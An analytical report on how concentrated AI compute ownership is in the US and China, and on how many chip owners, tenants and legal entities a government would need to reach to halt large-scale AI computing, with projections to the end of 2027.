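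The rise in concentration reduced the number of calls needed for a partial halt. Calling the five hyperscalers would have reached less than 70 percent of the world's compute in early 2024, but at least 70 percent by the end of 2025. The true change may be smaller than 8 points, since Epoch has tracked Google's TPUs only from 2023. Older TPUs would have added more to Google's share in early 2024 than two years later, when the total was much larger.

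### More owners above a fixed size

The first three rows use the site data Epoch AI published in June 2026. They exclude Fluidstack because its Lake Mariner site turned out to hold chips belonging to two owners. The last row uses the November data.

| Date | Largest US site | US sites of at least 100,000 H100e | Owners of those sites | Owners with a site at least half as large as the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
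| End of 2024 | 100,000 H100e | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| End of 2025 | 470,000 H100e | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| 11 June 2026 | 760,000 H100e | 22 | 7 | 5 |
| Late November 2026 | 1.475 million H100e | no count | 7, possibly 8 or 9 | 5 |

The record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. If an owner's largest site is always a fraction f of the record, the owner passes any fixed size later than the record holder by

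7 × log₂(1/f) months

An owner whose largest site is at half the record is 7 months behind the leader, and one at a quarter is 14 months behind. CoreWeave's largest site was at about a quarter of the record when it passed 100,000 H100e in February 2026, 17 months after SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 did. Companies will keep passing that threshold as long as they grow, even if they never catch up with the leaders.

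Better chips also make the threshold easier to reach. SpaceXAI's small cluster in Atlanta, mostly H100s, needs 17.3 megawatts for about 11,500 H100e, according to Globaia. At that ratio, 100,000 H100e would need about 150 megawatts, compared with about 72 megawatts using Google's TPUv7. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, more slowly than the record for compute.

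The number of large sites has grown faster than the number of owners. It doubled from 11 to 22 in less than six months, and CoreWeave was the only new owner. Officials would have had to add only one company to their list, but the companies on it would have had twice as many large sites to shut down.

### Owners close to the record

A fixed threshold becomes easier to pass every month, so it is a poor guide to how many companies are at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated in November 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100e, 25 times the threshold. Counting the owners with a site at least half as large as the largest site avoids this problem.

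By that measure, SpaceXAI and Google were at the frontier at the end of 2024. A year later, Google had dropped out and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had joined SpaceXAI, making four owners. Meta became the fifth in June 2026. The June data suggested the count would fall to four in July, because Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1.1 million H100e, more than twice its estimate for Oracle's Abilene campus. In late October, however, Epoch raised its estimate for Abilene from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e, so Oracle may never have dropped out.

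The latest count is also sensitive to small changes in the data. In Epoch AI's November data, half the record is about 738,000 H100 equivalents, and Meta and Microsoft are only 4 percent above that. In a slightly earlier copy of Epoch's data, Google had one of the five largest sites and Meta did not.

The first three rows all come from one edition of Epoch's data, so the data's growing coverage cannot explain the increases between them. The wider coverage has also added more sites than owners. For example, Meta owns two sites above 100,000 H100e, at Aiken and Los Lunas, that were missing from the data in June.

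The count for the end of 2024 is probably too low, however, because the data mostly leave out sites that opened before that year. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2024 that Meta was training models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, but the June data don't include that cluster. Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, had an estimated 80,000 H100e but could have had over 100,000, given Epoch's margin of error. Microsoft's first site above the threshold has an estimated opening date of 1 March 2025 but may have opened months earlier.

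One to four companies may have passed the fixed threshold by the end of 2024, and two to four may have had a site at least half as large as the record. The number of American companies near the frontier may have changed little since then.

### From public to private owners

Governments and universities used to own a much larger share of the most powerful AI machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of the computing performance in its dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025.

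The public sector's share of the largest machines has kept falling. When the US government's El Capitan supercomputer became the world's fastest by the usual scientific test in November 2024, it had a little under half the 8-bit compute of Colossus 1. Two years later, it has about 3 percent of the 8-bit compute of Colossus 2. In 2019 a government could have halted much of the largest-scale AI computing by instructing its own laboratories and universities, but now it would need companies to cooperate.

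### Tenants change faster than owners

SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 and used it for its own models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

An official with a list of chip owners from before the deal would still call the right company, but a list of developers from that time would be wrong because Anthropic would now be the one to stop the models running there. Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct such changes afterward. The June data list Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in the rows for 2024, apparently because the table records only the latest user.

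Developers have also spread their work across more chip owners. Anthropic added CoreWeave and SpaceX in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. The number of chip owners a government must call to stop one developer's models can therefore rise quickly, even if no new owner enters the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also growing faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch's illustration, their share grows by a third each year, which would bring it to 27 to 36 percent by the end of 2027. A halt that reached only these two companies would then stop nearly twice as large a share of the world's compute as at the end of 2025.

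### New buyers and owners on paper

Nvidia's sales suggest that the hyperscalers' share may have stopped rising. The five companies probably accounted for about 63 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue for most of 2025, but slightly over half (53 percent in Epoch AI's model) in the quarter ending in January 2026. Nvidia said other customers had led its growth.

Nvidia's data center revenue grew 22 percent that quarter. If the five companies' share fell from 63 to 53 percent within the quarter, their purchases grew by about 3 percent and everyone else's by 55 percent. Nvidia gave no figure for the previous quarter, so their share may have fallen more gradually.

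Nvidia makes about 65 percent of the world's AI compute. A 53 percent share of its revenue corresponds to at most 56 percent of its chips, once the largest buyers' discounts are included. If new chips come from the same mix of manufacturers as existing ones, the hyperscalers' share of them is at most

0.65 × 0.56 + 0.35 = 0.71

This assumes that the hyperscalers get every chip not made by Nvidia, although Huawei's chips go to Chinese customers. If buying continued at these rates, the hyperscalers' 71 percent share would therefore fall. That would not necessarily add many American owners, because Nvidia's other customers include foreign cloud companies as well as SpaceXAI and CoreWeave.

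Some new owners exist mainly as legal entities. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) lists the AI XPV Platform, rather than Fluidstack or Anthropic, as the owner of the chips in Anthropic's part of the Lake Mariner campus. Broadcom set up the platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone (Broadcom, 2026). Its first transaction, worth $35 billion, covers more than a gigawatt of compute for Anthropic.

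Quartz (2026) reports that an Apollo unit created a special-purpose company, which bought the chips with debt and equity and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the debt. Such a company usually has no engineers, so calling it would probably not get any machines switched off. Officials would still call Anthropic or Fluidstack, so the company adds a legal owner to the records without adding an actor a government must reach.

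This could make ownership data much less useful. Broadcom wants the platform to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the ratio of compute to power planned for Lake Mariner, that would be about 28 million H100e, or 20 million if the 20 gigawatts include cooling. Either amount would at least equal the computing power of all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The investors have so far announced only about the first gigawatt.

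The hyperscalers may also turn to outside investors. Epoch AI projected in June that their combined capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. If they put chips into separate companies to raise money, more companies would be recorded as owners, but the hyperscalers would still control the chips.

Jon Peddie Research's *Because 138 are not enough* reports that Anthropic is considering designing its own chips, at a cost of about $500 million per design cycle, but has no formal program. Designing a chip does not determine who owns it, as Anthropic's leased TPUs show.

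SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, could become a large chip owner. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* expects it to own the hardware at two Stargate sites, in Texas and Ohio, based on announcements from 2025. But Baxtel's *SB Energy* reports that an OpenAI affiliate leases the first building at the Texas site from a SoftBank company. A tenant that leases a whole building often supplies the chips itself, so SoftBank may be only the landlord. If OpenAI owns the chips, it would not be an additional actor, because a government would already have it on its list of developers.

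### Mergers and failures

A merger reduces the number of actors only if both companies own chips. In July 2025, CoreWeave agreed to buy its landlord, Core Scientific, whose shareholders rejected the deal that October. If the deal had gone through, the number of chip owners would have stayed the same, but officials would have lost an independent landlord to call if CoreWeave refused to halt.

Neoclouds that have borrowed heavily could also fail, especially if rental prices fall or a large customer leaves. A hyperscaler might then buy the chips, reducing the number of actors, or lenders might sell them in small lots to many buyers, increasing it. In an American bankruptcy, the company's managers often stay in charge under court supervision, so they would probably still be the people to call. So far demand has helped the neoclouds. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting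 a GPU had risen about 30 percent that year.

### China's growth and targets

China's official total for AI compute reached 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177 percent in a year, according to the news report *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*. That implies about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025, close to the official total of 748 from earlier that year. The total doubled in the second half of 2025 but grew 37 percent in the first half of 2026.

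The same article describes the industry ministry's plan for 2026 to 2030, which sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS. China had 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July, so reaching the target would take growth of about 37 percent a year. If growth stayed at 177 percent, China would pass the target by the end of 2027. The ministry has either set a cautious target or expects growth to slow sharply.

The ministry plans clusters with tens of thousands of accelerators, some with 100,000 or more. Huawei's Horinger campus, which has roughly 100,000, cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Few Chinese companies could afford such a cluster, so these plans favor Huawei, the largest platforms, the state carriers and perhaps a well-funded developer such as DeepSeek. Huawei's expansion at two sites, which Epoch AI expects to reach 141,000 and 151,000 H100e, would add two frontier-scale sites but only one owner.

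The official count of clusters with 10,000 accelerators rose from 42 to 52 (24 percent) in the first half of 2026, while total compute rose 37 percent. This is weak evidence that growth is coming from larger sites, because some of the new compute could be in small centers that the count excludes.

The plan also calls for separate computing resources to run trained models in various industries. That could bring in many more small owners. Beijing might therefore have to reach fewer companies to halt half of the country's compute, but more to halt nearly all of it.

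No reliable series shows how the number of large Chinese owners has changed. The June data include only one site in mainland China, Alibaba's Zhangbei.

### A projection to the end of 2027

The ranges for the end of 2027 are rough projections. They assume that governments do not restrict construction, that none of the seven largest American owners merge, and that some large sites open months late.

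| Measure | Latest figure | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest US site | 1.475 million H100e | 2–4 million H100e |
| US owners with a site of at least 100,000 H100e | 7, possibly 8 or 9 | 8–15 |
| US owners with a site at least half as large as the largest | 5 | 2–6 |
| Hyperscalers' share of world compute | 71% (end of 2025) | 61–70% |
| Chinese owners with a site of at least 100,000 H100e | 1, possibly 0 or 2 | 2–6 |

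Delays are common enough to matter. Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus campus to reach a million H100e in October 2026, but it had 770,000 in the November data. But Epoch's 2025 forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026 was close to the actual figure.

If the size of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 5.3 million H100e at the end of 2027. Known plans are smaller. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana could reach 3.7 million around 1 January 2028, and Google's Goodnight site in Texas could reach 2 million in October 2027. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.25 million.

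The number of owners with a site at least half as large as the largest depends heavily on when Hyperion opens. If it opens on time, perhaps only Meta and Google will have one. If it is late, SpaceXAI and Microsoft probably will too, and Amazon and Oracle could if their expansions finish early. The five largest planned sites by power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) belong to Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and SpaceXAI, so none would add a new owner to a government's list.

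New names are more likely among the smaller sites. The low figure of eight American owners adds only the owner of Anthropic's chips at Lake Mariner, which may be a company that exists only on paper. Reaching 15 would require adding most of the other candidates, including the neocloud at Core Scientific's new halls, Tesla, Nebius, Core42 and the unnamed owners at two leased sites in Virginia and Texas.

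The hyperscalers' share depends mostly on chips that manufacturers had not yet sold at the end of 2025. If the world's stock triples each year, it will be nine times as large after two years, and eight ninths of it will be new. If the hyperscalers buy a share m of the new chips, their share of the total will be

(1 ÷ 9) × 71% + (8 ÷ 9) × m

If m is between 60 and 70 percent, the result is between 61 and 70 percent. Reaching 70 percent of the world's compute might then take up to eight calls instead of five, and the most likely additions are CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and Anthropic.

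The low end of the Chinese range consists of Huawei and ByteDance. DeepSeek's planned site may open too late to count. Alibaba could also pass the threshold, as could a state carrier and the owner of the Zhengzhou cluster. But a cluster of 100,000 Huawei 910C chips would fall short, at about 77,000 H100e.
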